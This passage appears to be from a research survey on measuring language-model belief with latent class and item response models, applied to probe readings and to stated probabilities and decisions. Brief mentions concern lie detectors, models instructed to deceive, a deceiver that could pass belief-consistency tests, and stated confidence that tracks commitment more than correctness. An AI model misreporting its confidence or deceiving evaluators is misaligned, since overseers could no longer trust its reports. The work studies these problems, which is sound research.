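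Sampled answers to the same question can vary between tries, but the same text run through the same network gives the same activation, apart from rounding. In the activation design, P(yes | θ) is therefore the share of propositions at position θ that score "true" on a given column, not the chance that one proposition would score "true" on another try. The errors come from wording, subject matter and the probe, so repeating the measurement doesn't average them out, and adding indicators helps only if their errors differ.

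### Why layers make poor indicators

The easiest way to get many readings is to put a probe on every layer. A single pass of a statement through a 32-layer model then gives 32 readings. *DePass* (2025) trains one logistic regression per layer on the final token and reports accuracy that often exceeds 90% in the middle and late layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites earlier work in which probe accuracy rose quickly over the first half of the network and then hardly improved. Half the layers might therefore give good readings of every proposition.

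They would not be independent readings. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the effect of a layer as

x_(i+1) = x_i + c_i

where x_i is the activation that enters layer i and c_i is what the layer adds. If a researcher uses the same truth direction w throughout, the score after the layer is w · x_i + w · c_i, which contains the whole of the previous score. Suppose an unusual place name lowers the score at layer 12 for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. The score at layer 13 starts from the same error. If every layer added an equal amount of new, unrelated error, the errors at layers 16 and 20 would still have a correlation of √(16/20), or 0.89.

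Measurements on real networks agree with this picture. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the activations of adjacent layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise the similarity between all the layers of a network in one number:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, and ρ(k) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between layers that are k steps apart. The sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D ranges from 1, when all the layers are alike, to L, when they have nothing in common. In models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D was between 1.15 and 2.30.

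Gahtan and colleagues warn that D does not count independent observations and that a low value does not mean the later layers contribute nothing. They prove that even if every layer added something unrelated to all the others, D would stay below 2, because each layer keeps what came before. This makes it harder to choose indicators, since the overlap comes largely from the architecture and switching to another language model of the same type won't remove it.

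Readings of the same belief would correlate across layers even if local independence held, so a high correlation does not by itself show a violation. The layer equation is stronger evidence of a violation because it shows that errors pass from one layer to the next along with everything else.

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of the seven model families they studied. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. An error may therefore shrink at the next layer instead of persisting in full. The layers still aren't independent, because interventions showed that a layer's correction depends on the size of the previous layer's contribution.

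Ignoring the overlap makes a researcher overconfident. In the earlier two-class example, one yes to the first question raises the probability that a proposition is believed from 0.60 to 0.87. Entering that same yes three times, as if it were three separate indicators, raises the probability to 0.99, although the copies add no evidence.

A testlet is a group of test questions about one reading passage. According to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, analyses that ignore testlets overestimate the precision of ability scores and give biased estimates of question difficulty and discrimination. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use latent class models to evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests measuring the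 same biomarker tend to make errors together, and that ignoring this can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. If the same method were applied to propositions instead of patients, it could give a biased estimate of the share of propositions that the language model believes.

One repair is to merge a bundle into one item with more answer categories. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* instead keeps the items separate and gives each bundle its own factor, in addition to the common factor that affects every item. For latent class models, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* lists extra dependence terms and random effects as the usual options. The autoregressive approach of *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* looks like the closest match, because it was designed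 for dependence between successive test items and layers also come in a fixed order. But none of these repairs adds information that the layers don't contain. It is simpler to use one layer, or to average a block of layers into a single column.

### Heads, tokens and competing probes

An attention head is one of several parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Heads in the same layer work from the same input, while heads in later layers also receive the output of earlier heads. Some pairs may still be fairly independent. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) switches off pairs of heads in a small network that classifies jets of particles. For one pair in the first layer, switching off each head separately caused performance losses that added up to 2.24, but switching off both together caused a loss of only 0.73, so the two largely duplicate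 each other. Pairs that combined a head from the first layer with one from a cluster in the second contributed almost independently. The physics model has very few heads, and duplicated function is not the same as correlated error, but the result suggests choosing heads by their function as well as their location in the network.

Readings at different tokens have the same weakness as readings at different layers. The activation at each token depends on the tokens before it, so an error at the word "Canada" can also affect the reading at the full stop.

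A researcher might instead apply several published probes to the same text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) runs ten truth and lie probes on Llama 3.3 70B at layers between 18 and 36. The probes come from different research groups, which should make some of their errors differ, but they all read the same forward pass and may still share other errors. A lie probe may also respond to an intention to deceive when a truth probe does not, so one latent variable may not cover both.

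### Labels that every probe shares

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses human labels to fit a truth probe. It subtracts the average from a Gemma model's layer 20 activations, then uses regression to relate them to two labels for each statement, which mark it as true or false and as affirmative or negated. The truth direction is the part of the fit associated with the true-or-false label. On activations recorded under instructions to deceive, this direction had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement scored above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

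The second label stops negation from distorting the truth direction, but a person still assigns the first. If every probe learns from such labels, all the columns may share a bias, for example toward what most people believe, and the latent variable then includes that bias.

This is harder to detect than copying between layers. If only two of six columns share an influence, a researcher can see that they correlate more than the model predicts, but an influence on all six looks exactly like the latent variable. A latent class model fitted to ten such probes might therefore fit perfectly and still measure what the labellers would have said instead of what the language model believes.

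Training each probe on a different kind of statement helps with errors specific to one dataset, but not with errors that arise because all the statements labelled true share some property besides truth. Methods without labels avoid this problem, but one of them, Contrast-Consistent Search, can settle on features unrelated to truth. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of probes without labels and keeps the most confident one. A latent class model would keep them all and weight each by its estimated reliability, but it too would go wrong if most of the probes had found the same irrelevant feature.

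Another kind of reading needs no truth probe. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) takes an internal representation, has the language model repeatedly put it into words, and counts how often particular content, such as "Paris", appears. The count could serve as a column in the activation design. But the count depends on the model's ability to describe its own activations, so it shares some of the weaknesses of ordinary answers.

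### Readings from separate passes

If each wording of a proposition is run through the network separately, activations from one pass can't be copied into another, as they can between layers and tokens within a pass. Such copying keeps layers and tokens from being independent measurements. The errors for different wordings can still be correlated, because the same network processes every wording and the wordings usually share names and subject matter.

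Arora and colleagues measured such overlap in a language model's answers. For each pair of prompts, they calculated what share of the inputs that at least one prompt got wrong were wrong under both. If two prompts were each 60% accurate and erred independently, the overlap would be 25%, because both would fail on 16% of inputs and at least one would fail on 64%. The measured overlap averaged 42% for prompts that used the same template with different worked examples, and 40% for prompts with different templates. On nine tasks their method detected dependencies between prompts, and modelling those dependencies raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points and at most 9.6.

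These figures probably overstate the problem for measuring belief, because Arora and colleagues counted an answer as an error when it disagreed with the correct label. If a language model firmly believes a falsehood, it will get that input wrong under every prompt, even if its answers are independent given that belief. The figures do show that changing the template is not enough to make errors independent of each other given the correct label. A latent variable for the model's own belief would account for part of the remaining overlap, but nobody has measured how much for activations.

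Translations change more of the wording than paraphrases do, which should separate the errors further. They also change the activation in ways unrelated to truth. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) uses these changes to infer which language an activation represents, by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the activations at each layer, with one curve per language. A probe trained only on English may therefore be inaccurate on French, so training one for each language would be safer. A model may also have learned a fact in one language but not in another, in which case the two columns measure different things.

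Adding context before the statement is riskier because the context may change the belief itself. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) checks for such changes by giving a model the same query before and after it carries out a task. If a paragraph arguing that Toronto is in the United States changes what the model believes, the later reading is a correct measurement of the new state, not a noisy measurement of the old one. Unrelated filler text is less likely to change the belief than text about the proposition.

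### Getting more from contrast pairs

A contrast pair gives only two views of a proposition, and two yes-or-no indicators cannot determine even a two-class model. Contrast-Consistent Search can work with two views because its loss function adds assumptions. Medical statisticians sometimes add outside knowledge instead. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses prior information about the accuracy of the standard test. Truth probes have no comparable record, because their accuracy on settled facts may not carry over to what a model believes about other matters.

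A better solution is to use several contrast pairs per proposition and treat each pair as one indicator with four values: only the statement scores "true", only the negation does, both do, or neither does. Three differently worded pairs give three such indicators, which are enough to identify up to five classes by the theorem of Kruskal that Allman and colleagues use. A three-class model has 29 parameters and the data provide 63 free proportions, which leaves 34 degrees of freedom to test the fit.

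Local independence now has to hold only between the wordings. Within a pair, the statement and its negation may be related in any way, so one doesn't have to be the mirror image of the other. The "neither" state also has its own response pattern.

Using a different wording for each column comes closest, of the choices above, to meeting the assumptions. The researcher would run each wording in a separate pass, with sentence structures as different as possible, and take one reading per pass from a single layer or an averaged block. Each wording would have its own probe, trained on statements that the other probes never saw, so that quirks of one training set don't affect every column. The propositions should also vary in form, because a thousand sentences built on "The city of X is in Y" are less informative than a thousand unrelated claims. All the columns would still share the same labels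 and network.

The researcher can then check for leftover dependence as test designers do, by subtracting the fitted model's prediction from each response and correlating what remains for every pair of items. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation* does this for the 253 pairs among the 23 items of a Swedish questionnaire on how well cities suit older people. The average leftover correlation was −0.044, and 22 pairs exceeded the 0.156 threshold for concern. In all but one of those pairs, both items were on the same topic, such as housing or transport. The analysis merged the 23 items into nine bundles. With activations, the researcher would look for similarly high leftover correlations between wordings that share a structure or a language.

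### The nearest existing fit to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, have fitted a model with both classes and continuous factors to activations, though for a different purpose. It is called a mixture of factor analyzers, and it describes an activation x as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here k is a class, which they picture as a region of activation space, and μ_k is the region's centre. The vector z holds ten continuous factors, and W_k converts them into an offset from the centre. Each region has its own W_k, so the directions in which activations vary can differ from one region to another. The last term, ε, is noise. Summing over the regions gives the probability density of an activation:

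p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ)

N is the normal distribution, π_k is the share of activations in region k, and Ψ holds the noise variance for each number in the activation. The noise in one number is unrelated to the noise in any other, which is the local independence assumption again. The rows of this data table are tokens from ordinary text, and the columns are the thousands of numbers in each activation.

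Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these models on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each training run used 100 million activations. They fixed the number of regions and factors in advance, partly to keep the computation manageable, so their results do not show how many classes or dimensions the activations require.

Some regions were narrow and contained a single word, such as "in" or "National", in varying contexts. Others covered a broad subject such as films or emotions. In one film region, the centre represented genres in general, and separate factors distinguished fantasy, television and spy stories. Most of Llama's regions were broad even when there were 32,000, while Gemma's became narrower as their number grew. Subjects often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their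 three nearest neighbours. The number of regions therefore does not give the number of concepts, and the same caution would apply to counting belief states.

They then tested whether the parts of the mixture model correspond to anything the language model uses. In the localization test, a researcher looks for the part of an activation that represents a variable, such as the continent of a named entity, and checks whether changing only that part changes the answer as expected. For continents in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders (which build each activation from one large dictionary of directions) and 84.2% for the best supervised method. The mixture did worse than the supervised method, 80.2% to 92.0%, when the variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

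The region centres alone kept the score for continents at 86%, but without the factors the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. This suggests that a network may need both classes, represented here by the region centres, and continuous scales, represented by the factors.

The steering test moved activations toward a region's centre after the words "I think that", and another language model rated the continuation for fluency and fit with the region's theme. The mixture's median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the mixture did poorly at one of Llama's two layers. Prompting the model to discuss the theme worked better than both, as did a supervised steering method.

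Shafran and colleagues did not build the mixture to measure belief, and nothing in it refers to truth. Its regions mostly correspond to words and subjects. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" would probably fall in the same region, so any difference in truth would have to appear in the offset, along with everything else that varies there.

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class or item response model to belief indicators taken from activations. Five searches of arXiv found none, though such work could exist elsewhere or under other names. A few studies do something similar. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) estimates whether unlabelled statements are truthful, but it scores how far each activation extends along a dominant direction rather than modelling several indicators. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class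 probe includes a "neither" class, but it learns its classes from labelled examples.

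## Graded belief: one latent number behind many answers

Someone can be certain that Vienna is the capital of Austria and only fairly confident that it will be sunny there tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes qualitative belief, which a person either has or lacks, from quantitative belief, which comes in degrees from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a bag holds four red marbles and one blue one, a sensible person believes to degree 0.8 that a marble drawn at random will be red.

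Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out two accounts of what this number describes. Mentalists think it describes a real mental state that, together with the person's goals, causes behaviour. Behaviourists treat it as a summary of choices. On their account, someone who would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the marble is red has a degree of belief of 0.8 that it is red. But as *Probabilism*, a chapter on decision theory, points out, choices also depend on what a person wants, so the betting account has to assume that only the money matters to them. This assumption is harder to defend for a language model, because nobody knows what it wants, if it wants anything.

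Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Stated probabilities and repeated answers

Keeling and Street object to taking a model's stated confidence as its degree of belief, because the reply is one random draw from several the model could have given. For example, a model that answers "75%" when asked how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* could have given a different number.

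Stated confidence may also measure how willing a model is to commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.26.

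That result alone doesn't count against treating the ratings as beliefs, since a mistaken belief should also guide action. The follow-up gives more reason for doubt. Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, and what remained still predicted the choice but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to include some readiness to stand by an answer largely regardless of the evidence for it.

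Another approach is to ask the same question many times. If "David Fincher" comes up in 95 of 100 replies, the degree of belief might be 0.95. Keeling and Street's main objection concerns temperature, a setting chosen by the user that controls how random the replies are. The model gives each possible token k a score x_k, and the chance of producing it is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two answers are possible and their scores differ by 1. The favourite then appears 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, although nothing inside the model has changed.

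In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling temperature of a model trained to forecast news events. As they raised it from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of replies that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy stayed near 37%. Agreement among replies and stated confidence therefore can't both track the model's degree of belief.

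Repeating a question fails even more clearly as a measure of certainty when the question involves chance. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" every time they were asked to flip a coin, which doesn't mean they were certain that coins land heads. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a specified probability, and the share of "1" answers jumped abruptly instead of rising steadily with the requested probability.

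### Why a probe score of 0.5 is ambiguous

A linear probe's score depends on how far an activation lies from the boundary between "true" and "false", but a given distance doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of belief. Doubling all of a probe's weights changes a score of 0.73 to 0.88 without moving the boundary or changing any activation's distance from it. When a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, logistic regression keeps increasing the weights unless the researcher adds a penalty for large ones. A score of 0.99 may therefore depend as much on the penalty as on the model.

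Scores in the middle are also hard to interpret. A useless probe might give 0.5 to every statement, while a good one might give 0.97 to "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and 0.5 to "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." Both give 0.5 to the statement about stars, but only the good probe's score is evidence that the model is unsure.

A calibrated probe can still be useless. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A probe can also rank statements well but have a badly placed midpoint. Sarfati and colleagues found that two types of probe on the same forecasting model separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, but one type was persistently overconfident.

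Even a probe that does well on both counts may not measure belief. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. If the model believed those forecasts to degree 0.93, a probe that output 0.70 would match the outcomes better but measure the model's belief less accurately.

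Having several indicators helps distinguish an unsure language model from a useless probe when a score is near 0.5. An item response model assigns a useless probe a discrimination near zero, so its scores have little effect on the estimated belief. If several probes with high discrimination all give scores near the middle for one proposition, the language model is probably unsure of it.

### When a belief suffices to explain actions

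A number that represents a belief should help explain what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how to test this without knowing the model's goals. They ask a model for the probability that each patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then check whether a roughly rational agent who believed those probabilities could have made those decisions.

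"Roughly rational" has an exact meaning here. The agent chooses the probability q_a of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ_a q_a U_a − C(q)

where U_a is the expected value of the action given the agent's belief, and C is a cost that depends on the whole set of probabilities. The cost term lets the agent make random choices or stay close to a default policy, so the definition covers many kinds of imperfect decision-maker.

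Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent must satisfy two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that once the belief is known, the action carries no further information about the truth. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have it and only 20% of the others do, the decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out, so the 30% can't be the whole belief behind them.

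The other condition is cyclic monotonicity. For a yes-or-no unknown, it requires that as the degree of belief in the disease rises, choices shift toward actions that are more valuable if the patient has it. When both conditions hold, the data look exactly like those of some agent of this broad type who holds the stated belief, but this doesn't prove that the model holds it. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass, and that an agent who reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test.

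The tests covered four medical diagnosis tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though most failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the disease by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and 15% for Llama. Choices rose strictly with the stated probability in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated this condition.

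A stated probability is therefore a useful but incomplete summary of what drives a model's decisions. Researchers can treat it as one of several indicators and infer the belief from all of them.

### A latent variable model of sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder do this with nine language models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose three domains, each with 500 cases and one yes-or-no unknown per case. In the medical domain, the unknown is whether a patient described in a short profile has chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, it is whether a given player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it is whether the average survey response in a social science experiment is higher under condition A than under condition B.

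Each model answered 16 prompts about every case:

| Type of answer | Number of prompts | Response function |
|---|---|---|
| A probability between 0 and 1 | 1 | Beta |
| One of five ordered categories | 2 | Ordered logistic |
| A yes-or-no decision | 13 | Logistic |

One of the 13 decisions is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 cover four thresholds, each worded in three ways. For a threshold of one third, one prompt is an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another describes a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. In the third, missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected points. If z is the degree of belief that the patient has the disease, the bet gains 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on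 average, which is positive when z exceeds one third. The other thresholds are 20%, 10% and 5%, for which the winning bet gains 4, 9 and 19 points.

The latent variable z is the degree of belief, and local independence holds given z. For each yes-or-no decision j, the model is

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)). This is the two-parameter item response model with θ = logit(z). Its threshold, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, is σ(−α_j / β_j).

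For the bet that pays off when belief exceeds one third, suppose the slope β is 2 and the intercept α is 1.386:

| Degree of belief z | logit(z) | 1.386 + 2 × logit(z) | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.80 |

The threshold is in the right place, but the model applies it loosely. A strict maximiser of expected points would never accept at 0.20 and always accept at 0.50. With a slope of 10 and the same threshold, the chance of accepting would be 0.1% at 0.20, 50% at the threshold and 99.9% at 0.50.

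We can also use the same numbers to infer belief from a decision. If the three degrees of belief in the table were equally likely to begin with, one accepted bet would raise the probability that z is 0.50 from 33% to 0.80 / 1.50, or 53%, and lower the probability that z is 0.20 to 13%. Fifteen other answers narrow the estimate further.

The two prompts with ordered categories ask how likely the event is, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and which of five ranges contains its probability. Their response function is Samejima's graded response model, with logit(z) as the position. The numerical probability follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1:

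stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The stated probabilities have mean z and scatter less when φ is larger. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, they average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The model rules out some patterns of answers because β must be positive. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if the response functions were flexible enough. They therefore require a higher z to make every "yes" more likely, which is cyclic monotonicity for yes-or-no choices.

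They fitted the parameters separately for each of the 27 combinations of language model and domain, using about 64% of the cases to estimate them and 16% to decide when to stop fitting. On the remaining 20%, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgements.

### How well one number predicts

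Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. The index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. For highly capable models, it was about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for less capable models. Their decisions still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, while the decisions of highly capable models came closer to a sharp threshold.

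These predictions used response functions fitted to earlier examples of the same prompts. A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of prompt absent from the training data. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one slope and one intercept for all twelve decisions with an explicit threshold t_j:

logit P(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(t_j)]

They fitted this equation to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then fitted it to some domains and predicted others, and finally predicted answers where both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. Accuracy fell much more for less capable models. A habit tied to one wording would not easily explain this transfer.

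 A shared quantity that the model compares with the instructed threshold is a more natural explanation.

A single stated probability captured most of this predictive power. In the best models, its concordance above chance was over 90% of that achieved by all the other answers together. If the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. This is compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because a stated probability can omit detectable information and still predict most decisions. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the full set of answers.

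The fitted thresholds show whether models follow the numbers in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed values in all three framings. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same action when it was described differently. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models may still have degrees of belief without reliably converting them into probabilities or decisions.

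Another experiment tested whether a belief belongs to a language model in general or to one run of it. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without committing to a number, and then gave five probabilities after each piece. With 30 cases per domain, each model gave 750 probabilities per domain. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from the same piece of reasoning generally predicted a model's other answers better than evidence from a different piece, which still had some predictive value.

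Sarfati and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter forecaster gave nearly the same average confidence on each question with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). This is still compatible with reasoning changing beliefs in individual runs, because they averaged over ten runs per question, and increases in some runs can cancel out decreases in others.

### What fixes the scale

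As in other item response models, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so the decisions and the two prompts with ordered categories cannot determine the numerical value of z. Only the numerical report fixes the scale, because we assume that stated probabilities match the model's own belief on average.

Suppose this assumption is false, and a model doubles its log-odds whenever it states a probability. When its degree of belief is 0.33, it states 0.20. The model correctly takes the two-to-one bet when its degree of belief is above 0.33, but the fitted threshold comes out at 0.20. The researcher would conclude that the model bets too readily, when in fact its stated probabilities are too extreme. The researcher cannot tell from the 16 answers which explanation is right.

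Kumaran's results cast some doubt on the assumption, although they concern the model's confidence in its own answers, not the probability of an outside event. Comparisons between framings are more robust because stretching the scale doesn't change whether two thresholds are equal or which is higher. If bets have a higher threshold than equivalent instructions on one version of the scale, they will have a higher threshold on any version.

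### How strong the evidence for one dimension is

Smolin and Wilder checked whether a more flexible model would predict better. One variant replaced the straight line in logit(z) with a rising curve made of straight segments that meet at seven fixed points. The other added a second latent variable:

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j1 logit(z₁) + β_j2 logit(z₂)

The slope on z₁ had to be positive, while the slope on z₂ could take either sign. The stated probability still depended only on z₁. For all 27 combinations, each answer was hidden in turn and predicted from the other fifteen. Both variants performed almost the same as the original.

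If a model's bets had shared another influence, such as a dislike of gambling that varied from case to case, the visible bets would have revealed it, and the two-dimensional model could have used it to predict the hidden bet. A large second influence on these answers is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one because each test set held at most 100 cases.

The choice of prompts also favours a single dimension. All 16 concern the same yes-or-no unknown, and a rational agent needs only one number to answer them. The result does not show that one dimension would be enough for prompts about different propositions, or to represent whether a proposition is unfamiliar, disputed or meaningless.

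In addition, every bet is on the event. If an alarming patient profile made a model more inclined to say yes to anything, that would look like a higher degree of belief. Bets against the disease would separate the two, because a model that believed more strongly in the disease would be less likely to accept them, while a model more inclined to say yes would be more likely to.

Offering bets in both directions would also test whether a single number describes the model's belief. At two-to-one odds, betting on the event is worthwhile if z is above one third, and betting against it is worthwhile if z is below two thirds, so at least one bet is worthwhile for every possible z. A model that consistently refused both would either be averse to betting or have no single degree of belief. In the second case, its state might be closer to a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

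None of the thresholds exceeds one third, so the decisions distinguish a belief of 0.1 from one of 0.3 much better than they distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. In the kidney disease domain, the highest of the five probability ranges starts at 29.72%, so measuring strong beliefs depends mainly on the stated probability and the verbal scale.

### What an activation version would need

Smolin and Wilder analysed only answers. To apply their model to activations, a researcher would replace the 16 prompts with readings from separate passes over differently worded statements. The cases should include many propositions that the language model is unsure about, because settled facts provide little information about the middle of the scale.

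Probe scores lie between 0 and 1, so the Beta distribution could describe them without first dividing them into categories. But only one indicator in the original model has a mean equal to z. Each probe would need its own slope and intercept:

mean score of probe j = σ(α_j + β_j logit(z))

These extra parameters account for probes that are overconfident or biased toward one answer, but they leave the scale of z undetermined. Setting that scale with stated probabilities would bring back the problem of distorted reports. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reads probabilities from a calibrated probe with three classes, but calibration ties the scale to the labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains some of its probes on how often a model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts. That target is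 graded, but it measures accuracy, which can be zero even when the model is confident.

Propositions about known chances might make a better anchor. After reading that a bag holds four red marbles and one blue one, a model that understands the description should believe to degree 0.8 that a random draw will be red. The researcher could set z to the known chance for a few hundred such propositions and estimate z for the others. The descriptions would have to vary a lot, or the probes might just detect the numbers in the text. The method also assumes that a belief of 0.8 about marbles looks the same in the activations as a belief of 0.8 about kidney disease. This is a demanding case of the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require.

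The choice of token and layer for the readings also matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shifted activations at a token next to the answer and found that the model's stated confidence rose or fell with the shift, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same shift one token later had no effect. Since reasoning changes beliefs within a run, readings and decisions should both follow the same reasoning.

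Even if one latent number is enough to explain a model's answers, it may not be enough to describe its activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions. Linear probes explained 39% of the variance in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the confidence computed from its output probabilities. Most of the variance they explained in each measure was independent of the other measure. Some of the difference between the measures may come from how the model uses a verbal scale, but the activations clearly contain more than one quantity related to confidence.

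The decisive test would be to infer z from activations alone and use it to predict decisions not used in the fit. In an encouraging result of this kind, Sarfati and colleagues found that when they added or removed evidence in a prompt, a probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated forecast in 84% of cases. A researcher could also shift the activations directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did along a confidence direction, which changed the rate at which Gemma declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. If z is a degree of belief that the model uses, raising it should make the model accept every bet on the event more often, by the amount the bet's fitted slope predicts, and accept every bet against it less often.

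## How to test the number of dimensions and classes

Smolin and Wilder tested for a second dimension of belief by adding one to their model and checking whether the model then predicted hidden answers better. Statisticians have several other ways to choose the number of dimensions or classes. These methods can give different results on the same data, so it helps to know what each one compares and when it goes wrong.

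### Likelihood with a penalty

Adding a class or a dimension never makes the best fit worse, because the larger model contains the smaller one as a special case. A higher likelihood is therefore not enough to justify the addition. Information criteria charge a price for every parameter. The two most common are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of cases and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. The researcher fits one class, then two, then three, and keeps the model with the lowest value.

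Suppose we have six yes-or-no indicators for each of 1,000 propositions. A two-class model has 13 parameters and a three-class model has 20. The third class must raise the log-likelihood by more than 7 to lower AIC, and by more than 24 to lower BIC. If the gain is 15, a researcher who uses AIC will report three classes and one who uses BIC will report two.

*A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in simulations, AIC tends to give too many classes, and BIC tends to give too few when there are fewer than about 300 cases. Often both values keep falling as the researcher adds classes, and the researcher then has to judge where the improvement levels off. Many analyses also fall short of the guidelines. Among the 279 that reported how many models they compared, only 60% included a model with one class, so the others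 could not have shown that there were no separate groups.

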